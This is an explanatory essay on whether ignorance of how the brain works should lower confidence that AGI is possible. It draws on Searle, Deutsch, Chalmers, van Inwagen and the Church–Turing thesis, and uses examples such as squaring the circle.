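# Whether ignorance of how the brain works should lower confidence that strong AI is possible

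## The question and the terms it turns on

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least 1950 over whether people could build one. Part of the argument is about the human brain, the one object that everybody agrees has general intelligence. Neuroscientists cannot yet explain how the brain produces that intelligence, and some people conclude that nobody should be confident a machine could be intelligent. Others accept the same neuroscience but reject the conclusion. The two groups disagree about how much ignorance of the brain should lower confidence that a machine could be intelligent.

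The everyday argument is that we do not understand the brain, so we do not know what a machine would have to do to match it, and so we cannot be confident that a machine ever could. An article in the magazine Skeptic argues that because neuroscience lacks a unifying theory, "we don't know what to build, much less how to build it." The essay *Alchemy 2 Electric Boogaloo* (2025) begins with a speck of dead brain tissue the size of a grain of sand, which holds 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. According to the essay, nobody knows where to start in modelling how the speck works, and this is where the dream of AGI "hits a wall".

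People who argue this way often cite the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have had a nearly complete map of the connections between them for years. In *Ghost in the Shell*, an essay drawing on doctoral work on such maps, Markert asked whether scientists now understand how the worm thinks and answered "Not at all." Programmers have also tried to emulate the worm's nervous system in a computer that could drive a robotic body, but their project, OpenWorm, was still unfinished after 15 years, according to *What It's Like to Be a Worm*. If nobody has managed to understand or emulate 302 neurons, the argument goes, confidence about anything like a human mind is premature.

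A reader's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warnings about AI, also mentions the worm. *[SEQ RERUN] A Premature Word on AI* summarizes his May 2008 post as arguing against the notion that building a friendly AGI is an insurmountable problem. The reader granted that AI should be possible in principle, but asked why anyone should expect it on a timescale worth discussing. The reader argued that evolution produced brains blindly, over millions of years, out of wet analogue cells, whereas engineers plan ahead, work fast and use digital circuits. Why, the reader asked, should engineers reproduce evolution's results within a few lifetimes, by such different means, when nobody can explain even a nematode?

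The reader doubted a date for strong AI because we don't know how the brain works. People usually draw a stronger conclusion from the same premise and doubt that a machine could be intelligent at all.

The premise is also unclear, because "understand" has no agreed standard. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025) collected the views of 12 neuroscientists, whose standards differed widely. Botond Roska thought that understanding the brain would mean understanding each cell, gene and protein, and that nobody would ever finish the task. Peter Dayan would be content with a coarse model that made good enough predictions or helped doctors design treatments. Dileep George, of the AI company DeepMind, counted the ability to build systems with human flexibility and common sense as part of understanding the brain. On George's standard, people who cannot build such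 a system fail to understand the brain almost by definition, so their lack of understanding is not separate evidence about whether they could build one. On Roska's standard, nobody will ever understand the brain, whatever engineers build. The inference needs a sense of "understand" somewhere between these, in which understanding the brain is distinct from building such a system but plausibly necessary for it.

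### Two meanings of "strong AI"

People use "strong AI" for two different claims, which has caused a good deal of confusion. The original meaning comes from the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) distinguished strong AI from "weak" AI, the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind. Strong AI was the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them.

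Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrived burned to a crisp, and he stormed out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger, though this was not stated. Searle denied that the machine understood the story, though he did not dispute its answers. He supported this view with his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the broader conclusion is that minds result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

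Outside philosophy, "strong AI" usually means AGI. In an online discussion called *What if Strong AI is just not possible?*, participants mostly argued about whether people could build a machine as capable as themselves, and consciousness was a side issue. The difference matters because a person can reject strong AI in Searle's sense and still expect AGI. Searle himself came close to this position. In a later chapter, *Can Computers Think?*, he expected computers to become much better at simulating human behaviour but called all such simulation irrelevant to whether they have minds. He also insisted that his refutation did not depend on the state of technology, because it rested on the definition of a digital computer. His argument is therefore based on a claim about programs rather than an inference from ignorance, and a complete neuroscience would not change whether it succeeds.

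The meaning of AGI has also drifted. OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others machines still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superhuman intelligence, or else ask whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Generality and level of ability are separate scales. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. For the question about the brain, the useful definition is behavioural: a machine counts as AGI if it can do about what people can do, across about the same range of tasks. Whether the machine is conscious is a separate question.

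### Five claims that people run together

Even with the words fixed, "a machine could be intelligent" can stand for several claims of very different strength:

1. A physical system can be intelligent.
2. An artefact, something that somebody has made, can be intelligent.
3. A digital computer can be intelligent.
4. People can find out how to build such a computer.
5. They will do so soon.

Anyone who accepts a claim on this list has to accept the ones above it, but can consistently reject everything below. At nearly every point on the list, some people have accepted the claims above and rejected those below.

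Some people do not even accept that a physical system can be intelligent. Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?* (2019) objects that many arguments for strong AI rest on the unproven assumption that only the material world exists. Someone who believes that an immaterial soul does the thinking would not count the brain as a physical system that is intelligent by itself.

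Searle took it as trivially true that some machines think, because people are machines in the sense of physical systems that perform operations. He also granted that an artefact could think if it were a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being, since duplicating the causes would presumably duplicate the effects. But he denied that running a program is enough for a digital computer to think in his full sense, with meanings and mental states.

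Stewartson, in a note on Substack, stops at the same place for an unrelated reason. He accepts that the brain is a physical learning system but holds that it is entirely analogue, so turning its workings into bits loses something essential. He expects analogue computers to come closer. His view raises a possibility that the list leaves out, that people find out how to build an intelligent machine but it is not a digital computer.

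The physicist David Deutsch wrote in a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, abridged on the Oxford Martin School's website, that "no brain on Earth is yet close to knowing what brains do" to achieve their abilities, but also that AGI must be possible. He argued from the universality of computation, a property of physical law which entails that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object to any desired precision. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarizes a later talk in which Deutsch called AGI inevitable and very hard, with no sign of being imminent. His 2012 remark that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades looks less defensible now than it did then. But he can still consistently hold that we know almost nothing about how the brain works and be nearly certain that a computer could do what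 it does.

Schank, whose program Searle had attacked, used to tell reporters that machines as smart as people would arrive within his lifetime. By 2008 he no longer believed this, partly because he was older and the field was barely closer to building them (Schank 2008, in *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?*). He still believed that people could create very intelligent machines, but he no longer thought those machines would be like us.

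Ignorance of how the brain works weakens some of these claims more than others. It barely weakens the claim that a physical system can be intelligent, because we can know that something works without knowing how. Searle opened his chapter by conceding that nobody knows in detail how the brain functions, then treated it as plain fact that brains cause minds. Someone who believes in souls may reply that a missing explanation is just what we should expect if the brain doesn't produce the mind alone, but that argument relies mostly on the belief in souls and only a little on the state of neuroscience. The claim about artefacts is nearly as safe, since a perfect copy of a brain would work even if its maker didn't understand it.

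The case is less clear for digital computers. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) remarks that Deutsch could have established that AGI is possible by pointing to the brain, since it seems natural that a machine could do what the brain does, but that he invoked universal computation instead. The example of the brain shows that some arrangement of matter is intelligent. Concluding that a program on a digital machine could be intelligent requires a further premise about computation. If the unknown facts about the brain might include something no program can reproduce, ignorance does count against the claim. Deutsch thinks the known laws of physics exclude this, and Stewartson thinks there is no reason to believe they do. "Possible" is also ambiguous here, since it may mean that nothing we know rules a thing out or that nature allows it.

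The inference is strongest against the claims that people can find out how to build an intelligent computer and that they will do it soon. In the discussion about strong AI, one participant asked what sort of principle could forbid it without also forbidding brains and computers, which exist. The person who had started the discussion then narrowed the question to why strong AI might prove impossible for human civilisation to build "in a century or ten". That question is easier to answer. Another participant argued that building human-level AI takes advanced tools, that advanced tools take advanced understanding, and that the human brain may have limits that keep people from ever understanding enough. On this account, no law of nature forbids strong AI, but people are not clever enough to build it, and their failure to explain the brain would be a symptom of that limit.

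### Credence, and how firmly to hold it

"Confidence" here means what philosophers call *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A person with a credence of 0.5 in a claim thinks it as likely true as false, and a person with a credence of 0.9 thinks it has a one in ten chance of being false. Each of the five claims implies the ones before it, so a consistent person's credence can't rise going down the list. Suppose somebody starts with the credences in the middle column below and then learns how little neuroscientists can explain. The numbers are invented for illustration.

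| Claim | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A physical system can be intelligent | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| An artefact can | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| A digital computer can | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| People can find out how to build one | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| They will do so soon | 0.42 | 0.11 |

This person has lowered their credence that people can find the method, if one exists, from 0.9 to 0.6, and their credence that people will find it soon, if they can find it at all, from 0.5 to 0.2. The news has made them much less confident in the prediction but has not changed the first three credences. Someone who saw only the last line might report that ignorance of the brain had made intelligent machines look unlikely, while someone who saw only the third might report that it had made no difference, and each would be right about the line they saw.

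Ignorance can also affect how firmly a person holds a credence, which everyday talk of confidence obscures. If careful tests have shown one coin to be fair, and a second coin might be biased to any degree in either direction, a sensible person has a credence of 0.5 that either coin will land heads on the next toss. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the credence for the tested coin hardly moves, while the credence for the unknown coin rises to 11/12, or about 0.92, assuming every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start. The person held the credence for the tested coin far more firmly, although both credences started at 0.5. Philosophers call this firmness *resilience*, and a resilient credence would move little if new evidence arrived.

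A person who learns how little anyone understands the brain might lower their credence that AGI is possible from 0.8 to 0.5, or might keep it at 0.8 but expect it to change a lot as neuroscientists learn more. "We cannot be confident" could describe either response, but only lowering the credence makes AGI a worse bet today. Ignorance alone also doesn't determine how far the credence should fall. A credence of 0.05 that a machine could be intelligent implies a credence of 0.95 that none could, which is also a confident opinion about something nobody understands.

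A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] A Premature Word on AI* recommended wider confidence intervals when a forecaster has less knowledge to constrain the answer. This is sound advice for predicting the year AGI will arrive, but widening the interval in both directions gives more weight to early dates as well as late ones. A true-or-false claim, such as the claim that a digital computer can be intelligent, has no interval of years to widen.

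People give three main answers to this inference. Some accept it, reasoning that nobody knows what the brain does, so nobody knows what to build, and confidence in AGI should fall. Others hold that the ignorance is irrelevant because the brain exists, and a thing that exists is possible whether or not anyone can explain it. Still others think AGI can be built before anyone understands the brain. The essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* states a strong version of this view in its title.

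## Not known to be impossible, and known to be possible

"A machine could be intelligent" can be a claim about what someone knows or a claim about machines. Something is *epistemically possible* for a person if nothing that person knows rules it out, so it can be possible for one person and not for another, and can stop being possible for someone who learns something new. Something is *objectively possible* if it could be the case regardless of what anyone knows, so a discovery can show that it is possible but can't make it possible.

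There are several kinds of objective possibility, some narrower than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) calls a thing logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Practical possibility is narrower still, because it also depends on particular circumstances, such as what a given person is able to do. Most philosophers add metaphysical possibility, which lies between the physical and the logical and covers ways the world could have been under different laws of nature. Whatever is possible in a narrower sense is possible in the wider ones, but not the other way round. For example, travelling faster than light is logically possible but physically impossible. The claims that a physical system, an artefact or a digital computer can be intelligent are about physical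 possibility. The claim that people can find out how to build such a computer is about practical possibility.

### Why the step from one to the other fails

It is easy to mistake epistemic possibility for objective possibility. In an email about whether strong AI is logically possible, Dan (2014, *Strong AI Hypothesis*) began with a sound test: a thing is logically possible if nothing makes it impossible on a priori grounds, meaning grounds that reasoning alone can supply. Dan then shortened this to not being able to rule the thing out, which depends on whether somebody has found such grounds rather than on whether they exist. Dan did allow that a person might overlook something, which is enough to show that the two tests differ.

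A task can be impossible without being known to be impossible, as squaring the circle was for more than two thousand years. The task is to draw a square with exactly the area of a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, in a finite number of steps. Greek geometers were working on it in the fifth century BC. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs a side of length √π. The geometer starts with a length of 1, and each step finds a point where lines or circles cross, which amounts to solving a linear or quadratic equation. The geometer can therefore construct only lengths obtained from whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. These are all algebraic numbers, which means each solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, as √2 solves x² − 2 = 0. If √π were algebraic then π would be too, because the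 square of an algebraic number is algebraic. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not algebraic, which showed that squaring the circle is impossible.

In 1881 no mathematician knew of anything that ruled out squaring the circle with compass and straightedge. The construction was therefore epistemically possible for all of them, although it was as impossible then as it is now. They also couldn't rule out that it was impossible. Mathematical statements don't vary with circumstances, so one that could be true is true. If failing to rule something out showed that it could be so, the mathematicians of 1881 would have had to conclude both that geometers can square the circle and that they can't.

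Perpetual motion is a different case. A machine that did work forever without fuel would put out more energy than it took in, which the conservation of energy rules out. A physicist can reject even a design too complicated to understand, because the principle covers every design. People who infer from our ignorance of the brain that AGI is impossible have no such principle, only a missing explanation, as the geometers did.

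| Status of a claim | Example | What would move a claim there from the middle row |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be possible | A table standing two feet to the left of where it stands | An actual case, a case similar in the ways that matter, or a derivation from a well-supported theory |
| Neither known | Squaring the circle, before 1882 | |
| Known to be impossible | Squaring the circle, since 1882; perpetual motion | A proof, or a well-supported law that conflicts with the claim |

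Failed attempts alone do not move a claim out of the middle row. By 1881, geometers had been failing to square the circle for more than two thousand years and had good reason to expect further failure, but nobody knew the construction to be impossible. A claim in the middle row may therefore deserve a credence of 0.02 or 0.98, depending on the evidence.

### Four ways of knowing that something is possible

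The safest way to show that something is possible is to find an actual case, since whatever is actual is possible. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri point out in *Moderate Modal Skepticism* that even someone who doubted every other kind of knowledge about possibility would have to grant this. But an actual case proves only that things of its own kind are possible. One participant in *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* objected that human existence proves intelligence is "evolvable" but leaves open whether it is "makeable". So if the brain does the thinking, this method supports only the claim that a physical system can be intelligent.

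One can get further by arguing from similarity. The philosopher Sónia Roca-Royes gives the example of an unbroken wooden table called Messy. She knows that Messy can break because an almost identical table, Twin-Messy, did break, and things made in a similar way from the same materials are liable to similar effects. Sjölin Wirling (2021), in *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, applies the account to a young horse, Joey, whose buyer wants to know whether he can jump a 1.3-metre fence with a rider. Other horses of the same breed and size do so regularly, so the buyer may conclude that Joey can. But no horse has set a precedent for 2.55 metres, because the record is 2.47. According to Sjölin Wirling, the buyer should be agnostic about that height, with no justification for believing that Joey could clear it or that he couldn't.

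The trouble with this method is that any two things are similar in countless ways. Schoonen (2022), in *Possibility, relevant similarity, and structural knowledge*, gives the example of a cat and a pillow that are both black, soft and made of atoms. The pillow is an artefact, but it doesn't follow that the cat could have been one. Similarity supports a conclusion only if the shared properties are connected, causally or in some comparable way, with the property in question. For example, whether a cup breaks depends on its material and the forces acting on it, but not on its colour. Schoonen argues that anyone who reasons this way must already know about those connections or have a shortcut that works without that knowledge.

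Ignorance of the brain is a serious problem here. Brains and computers both pass electrical signals and store information, and brains are intelligent. But neuroscientists can't yet say which properties of the brain make it intelligent, so it is unclear whether brains and computers are alike in the relevant ways, as two cups are, or only superficially, as a cat and a pillow are. Experience is also less help here. People knew that cups break long before they knew any chemistry, because they had seen many things break and many survive, and had learned which differences matter. But for most of history the only clear cases of general intelligence were humans, who all have the same kind of brain.

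The argument from similarity can apply to artefacts. The molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that Searle imagined would share every physical property of the original's brain, including whichever ones matter. The argument does not cover digital computers, because they share only some of those properties. Sjölin Wirling suggests extending it by building the missing similar case. Scientists who want to know whether a new virus could spread through a population can't release it to find out, so they build a model and study the spread there. Similarly, a program that reproduced everything a small animal's nervous system does would be some evidence that computers share the relevant properties, at least for small animals.

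One can also derive from a theory that something is possible. Physics textbooks describe many situations that have never occurred and have nothing to do with ordinary life, but physicists know they are possible because accepted theory entails it. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri mention quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics as sources of many examples. The philosopher Bob Fischer goes further and holds that a belief in any extraordinary possibility is justified only if it follows from a theory one is justified in believing.

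People who are confident about AGI often argue from the laws of physics, but they sometimes leave out a step. A commenter on *Could robots take all our jobs* reasoned that the brain is a physical system governed by the same laws as machines, so it must be possible in principle to build machines that can do every human job. Common laws guarantee that a perfect copy of a brain would behave like a brain, but not that a different kind of machine would. Stars and teapots also obey the same laws, yet a teapot can't fuse hydrogen. Deutsch supplies the missing step by arguing from the universality of computation that a general-purpose computer can, in principle, simulate any physical object. If he is right, the theory shows that a digital computer can be intelligent.

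The more uncertain premises a derivation has, the less likely they are all to be true. A credence of 0.9 in each of two independent premises gives a credence of 0.81 that both are true. Credence in the conclusion should be at least that high, since the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. Deutsch's principle also assumes enough time and memory, so it leaves open whether anyone could build a computer with enough of either, or find the right program for it.

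The remaining method, which philosophers have relied on most, is conceivability. Stephen Yablo holds that a person can conceive of something by imagining a world that they take to make it true, and that this is fallible evidence that the thing is possible. David Chalmers holds that conceivability guarantees possibility when it involves a positive, coherent picture of the situation that no further reasoning could undermine. He contrasts this with negative conceivability, which is merely being unable to rule something out by reasoning alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that negative conceivability often comes from ignorance. For example, people who don't know what water is made of can't rule out that it contains no hydrogen.

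Chalmers's conditions deal with the squared circle, since an ideal reasoner would have found Lindemann's proof, but it is doubtful whether human beings ever meet them. A more basic problem with using the method here is that Yablo and Chalmers hope to establish metaphysical possibility, which is wider than physical possibility. Someone who clearly and coherently imagines a thinking computer may be imagining a world with different laws of nature. Conceivability might show that the idea contains no contradiction, but that is weaker than any of the disputed claims about AGI.

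### Transparent iron

In "Modal Epistemology" (1998), Peter van Inwagen argued that people are far too ready to think they know what is possible. He granted that we know many everyday possibilities, for example that a table could have been two feet to the left or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. But he thought our judgement becomes unreliable far from ordinary life, much as eyesight does with distant objects. One of his examples was the question of whether a three-inch-thick sheet of iron could be transparent to visible light.

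Suppose someone tries to imagine transparent iron by picturing a Nobel Prize ceremony where the winner holds up what looks like a chunk of glass and is honored for discovering it. Van Inwagen replied that this is not yet a world with transparent iron in it. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains that the scene has to be detailed enough to exclude the alternatives, and here the chunk might just be glass. One would have to imagine the metal's structure in the kind of detail that physicists use to explain superconductivity. Van Inwagen made the same complaint about a naturally purple cow, which philosophers readily call possible without asking whether cow DNA could code for a purple pigment.

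Van Inwagen's argument is the best philosophical support for the everyday inference from ignorance. A film in which a robot jokes with its owner is like his Nobel ceremony. It shows what people would see if AGI existed, but it would look the same if the robot were an actor in a suit. To imagine AGI in the detail that van Inwagen required, someone would have to specify how the machine produces its intelligence, and nobody can do this even for the brain. The transparent iron example fits too. Glass proves that solids can be transparent, but it doesn't follow that iron can be. Likewise, brains prove that physical systems can be intelligent, but it doesn't follow from this alone that computers can be.

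Critics reply that the standard is too strict. In an example discussed in *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete*, Heimir Geirsson claimed to know that there could be a record player with no background noise, although he couldn't describe the technology. Applied consistently, van Inwagen's standard would also cast doubt on things he said we know, because nobody can describe the molecular structure of a world in which the table is two feet to the left, or how American history would have gone had Kennedy lived. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* reports that intuitions about these cases vary, from certainty about the table to mild puzzlement about the record player and real doubt about the cow. It proposes that we use analogy with familiar cases to tell which details we can leave out. That seems right, but for computers and brains it leads back to Schoonen's problem of knowing which similarities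 matter.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri doubt van Inwagen's assumption, taken from Yablo, that to know an unrealised state of affairs is possible we must imagine a whole world containing it. They prefer Timothy Williamson's account, on which we suppose that it is so, work out what would follow, and check for a contradiction. On this account, the difficulty grows with distance from how things actually are, and only roughly with distance from everyday life. A universe containing only two metal spheres orbiting each other is remote from everyday life, yet fairly easy to think through, because we can keep the known laws of nature. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri conclude only that remote possibilities are hard to know about, while van Inwagen concluded that we can't know about them.

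AGI is remote from everyday life as it was in 1998 but would need no new laws of nature, so on their measure it is more tractable than many cases philosophers discuss. The comparison with iron also fails because Deutsch appeals to a theory on which a computer can take on the behaviour of any other physical system, whereas physicists have no theory on which iron can take on the optical properties of any other solid, and what they know about the free electrons in metals suggests that it can't. Someone who accepts Deutsch's theory doesn't need to imagine how an intelligent machine would work, so van Inwagen's doubts about imagination don't apply to the derivation. They are still a good reason to distrust anyone whose confidence rests on how easy AGI is to picture.

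### What principle could forbid it?

Some people respond to the demand for evidence that AGI is possible by asking for a reason to think it impossible. One participant in the discussion of strong AI began by remarking that "Impossibility doesn't occur in isolation." When we discover that something is impossible, the participant said, we have generally found a principle that prevents it. The participant then asked what sort of principle could forbid strong AI while permitting brains and computers.

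This is a fair description of discoveries, and it fits both Lindemann's proof and the conservation of energy. But a principle makes things impossible whether or not anyone has discovered it. A geometer in 1800 could have asked what principle would rule out squaring the circle while allowing everything geometers had already squared. They could square any polygon, and in the fifth century BC Hippocrates of Chios had squared certain lunes, which are crescents whose edges are arcs of circles. A principle that allowed some curved figures and excluded the circle must have looked contrived. Such a principle did exist, but nobody could have stated all of it before Lindemann's proof in 1882.

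Any principle that forbade intelligence in all matter would forbid brains, so a principle against AGI has to depend on some difference between brains and the machines people can build. *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* includes a few candidates. Souls might belong only to human beings, or intelligence might depend on microscopic details of the brain that no simplified simulation could preserve. A hard search that finds no such difference is some evidence that none exists, and how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the search was to find a difference if there was one.

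The argument is much weaker against the claim that people will never manage to build AGI, because they could fail for practical reasons even if the laws of nature allow it. One participant compared the problem to running Google on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed in the nineteenth century, which would be logically possible but hopelessly slow. Another suggested that living cells might suit the kind of computation that intelligence requires, so that conventional computers would need many times as much power for the same results, but thought this unlikely because brain implants could already mimic small parts of the brain. A third pointed out that technical progress might stop.

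### Who has to prove it

Arguments about AGI often become arguments about who has the burden of proof. VoegelinView's *AI and the Dehumanization of Man* objects that people who expect strong AI call human beings machines, which implies that strong AI already exists in a sense and leaves them less to prove. The objection has some merit, because calling people machines in Searle's broad sense proves nothing about computers.

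A participant in the discussion of strong AI considered it overwhelmingly more likely to be possible than not. Their worry was the opposite one, that a story presenting both sides as equal would leave sceptical readers thinking the evidence was indecisive and they could keep their default belief. Each side would like its own view to be the default until somebody refutes it.

The fairest rule is that whoever claims knowledge has to support it. Someone who says AGI is known to be possible needs to give an actual case, a relevantly similar one or a derivation, while someone who says it is known to be impossible needs to give a principle that rules it out. If neither can do so, AGI is not known to be possible or impossible.

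But a rule about who must argue doesn't determine what anyone should believe in the meantime. A juror who is 70 per cent sure that a defendant is guilty should vote to acquit, because the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the juror's credence in guilt is still 0.7 after the verdict. The burden of proof also couldn't set credences by itself. Suppose people gave every unproved claim a credence below 0.1. Until someone settled the matter, they would have to give less than 0.1 both to the claim that a digital computer can be intelligent and to the claim that none can, although the two credences must add up to 1.

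In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences resolved to stop examining proposals for squaring the circle and any machine announced as perpetual motion. This was about 70 years before physicists established the conservation of energy and 107 years before Lindemann proved that squaring the circle is impossible. The rule put the whole burden of proof on the inventors and saved the Academy a lot of time. Members could have voted for the rule whether they gave the next proposal one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

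## The argument that brains already prove it possible

The most common reply to the argument from ignorance is that human brains are physical and intelligent, so a physical object can be intelligent whether or not anyone knows how brains work. This is an *existence proof*, an argument from an actual case. Similarly, physicists did not work out that nuclear fusion powers the Sun until the 1930s, but an astronomer in 1900 had no reason to doubt that a physical object could produce sunlight.

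The brain's modest size and power use strengthen the proof. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and grows from a single cell whose genome would fit on a memory stick, although it also needs years of experience. Intelligence therefore doesn't require enormous size or power. Scientists can measure the brain's weight and power use without a theory of how it thinks.

The most disputable premise is that the brain does the thinking by itself. The evidence for it includes the fact that a stroke in one part of the brain can take away speech and leave other abilities intact, and that an anaesthetic can stop thought altogether. Someone who believes in souls can reply that a broken piano also stops a pianist from playing. For anyone who accepts the premise, though, the existence proof makes the first of the five claims about as certain as any claim about nature. Each of the other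 four needs a further premise.

| Claim | Premise to add to the one before |
|---|---|
| A physical system can be intelligent | None, if brains do the thinking |
| An artefact can | It makes no difference whether the parts grew or somebody put them together |
| A digital computer can | A program can reproduce whatever the brain does that results in intelligent behaviour |
| People can find out how to build one | A method is within reach of human knowledge and resources |
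| They will do so soon | Progress is fast enough, and nothing stops it |

People who point to the brain as proof that AGI is possible usually mean the third or fourth claim, so they still have to argue for the added premises.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to supply these premises. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. By "emulation" he meant a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

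1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is something that keeps people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers did not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because doing so would make the conclusion trivial.

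Chalmers used "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts and interactions follow laws. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he saw no reason to make an exception for the brain. This inference draws on biology and physics in general, so it doesn't require an explanation of how the brain produces intelligence.

He gave two arguments for the second premise. First, if computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as we like, they can emulate any machine by simulating all its microscopic processes. Second, researchers keep learning more about biological machines and simulating them better, with no obvious limit.

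The theoretical support concerns what a digital computer can do in principle. A human brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, far too many for any foreseeable computer to track one by one, so a feasible emulation would have to work at a coarser level, perhaps that of neurons and synapses. Its makers would need to know which details they could leave out, and learning that depends on scientific progress. Ignorance of the brain therefore weakens the practical support much more than the theoretical support. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further and deny that anyone can model the brain well enough at any level.

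Even so, emulation is a good answer to the claim that we must explain intelligence before we can build it. Someone who can't read Greek can still copy out a page of it, provided the letters are legible. Similarly, people emulating a brain would need to know how its parts behave and how they are connected, but not why the whole is intelligent.

The third premise is true almost by definition. An emulation behaves approximately as a human does, and Chalmers stipulated that intelligence is measured by behaviour. This let him set aside Searle's objection and a similar one from the philosopher Ned Block.

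Other critics, including J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, have argued that no computer could match human thought. Lucas based his case on Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics. Chalmers replied that an AI need not be a computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he accepts that they are physical, so engineers might build a device that uses them too. This reply defends the claim that an artefact can be intelligent, but it doesn't show whether a digital computer can be.

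The objection Chalmers took most seriously was that the brain might not be wholly mechanical. If something non-physical affects what the brain does, and nobody can emulate or create it, human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he saw little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour in a way that a machine could not reproduce. But given how little we know about the brain and consciousness, he wrote, "I do not think the matter can be regarded as entirely settled."

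He put his credence that human-level AI would exist before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", although he would have been surprised to see it before 2040. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that the field's many failed predictions, some of them reasonable at the time, should lower our confidence.

Chalmers's credence is in human-level AI arriving before 2100, which requires both that it is possible and that people build it in time. For example, someone might have a credence of 0.55 that it will arrive by then, and a credence of 0.6 that it will arrive by then if it is possible. Their credence that it is possible must then be 0.55 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.92. So even someone who agrees with Chalmers about how little we know can be only modestly confident in the forecast and still be highly confident that human-level AI is possible.

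### Whether a computer can simulate any physical system

Chalmers's theoretical support for emulation relies on the same principle as Deutsch's argument, that a computer can simulate any physical object. Many writers call this the *physical Church–Turing thesis*. It is easily confused with the original Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in the 1930s. The original thesis is that a Turing machine, an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, can carry out any *effective method*. An effective method, such as long multiplication, is a finite set of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without any insight, to reach the answer in a finite number of steps. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing was describing what such a person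 could do.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) instead stated his principle in terms of physical objects. According to this early version, a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell the computer from the system.

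An ordinary Turing machine can't perfectly simulate every finite system in classical physics, because a classical system can be in a continuous range of states, which a machine working with separate symbols can only approximate. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate any real finite system, and that this was consistent with what physicists knew of the forces of nature. His quantum computer can't compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine can't, though it can do some tasks faster. The version of the thesis relevant to ordinary computers is weaker, and requires only that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy.

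Deutsch held that his principle is empirical, like the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute either principle, but a well-tested theory that violated one would count as a refutation. Quanta Magazine (2015) adds that Deutsch's principle might be provable from the laws of physics. Researchers also routinely use computers to approximate physical systems whose equations they can't solve exactly, which gives the principle some support.

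The original Church–Turing thesis does not support this argument. Church and Turing argued only about what people can calculate by rote, and a physical system might do something that no such calculation can reproduce. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Jack Copeland calls overlooking this limit the Church–Turing fallacy. One of his examples is Searle, who wrote in 1992 that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain and that this follows trivially from Church's thesis. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, notes that the mistake is widespread in cognitive science.

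Piccinini also distinguishes two physical theses. The modest one is that any physical system that computes can compute only what a Turing machine can. This leaves open whether the brain computes. The bold one extends this limit to every physical system, including the brain, but it is false if nature contains genuine randomness, which no Turing machine can generate. The bold thesis is also hard to state precisely for quantities that vary continuously.

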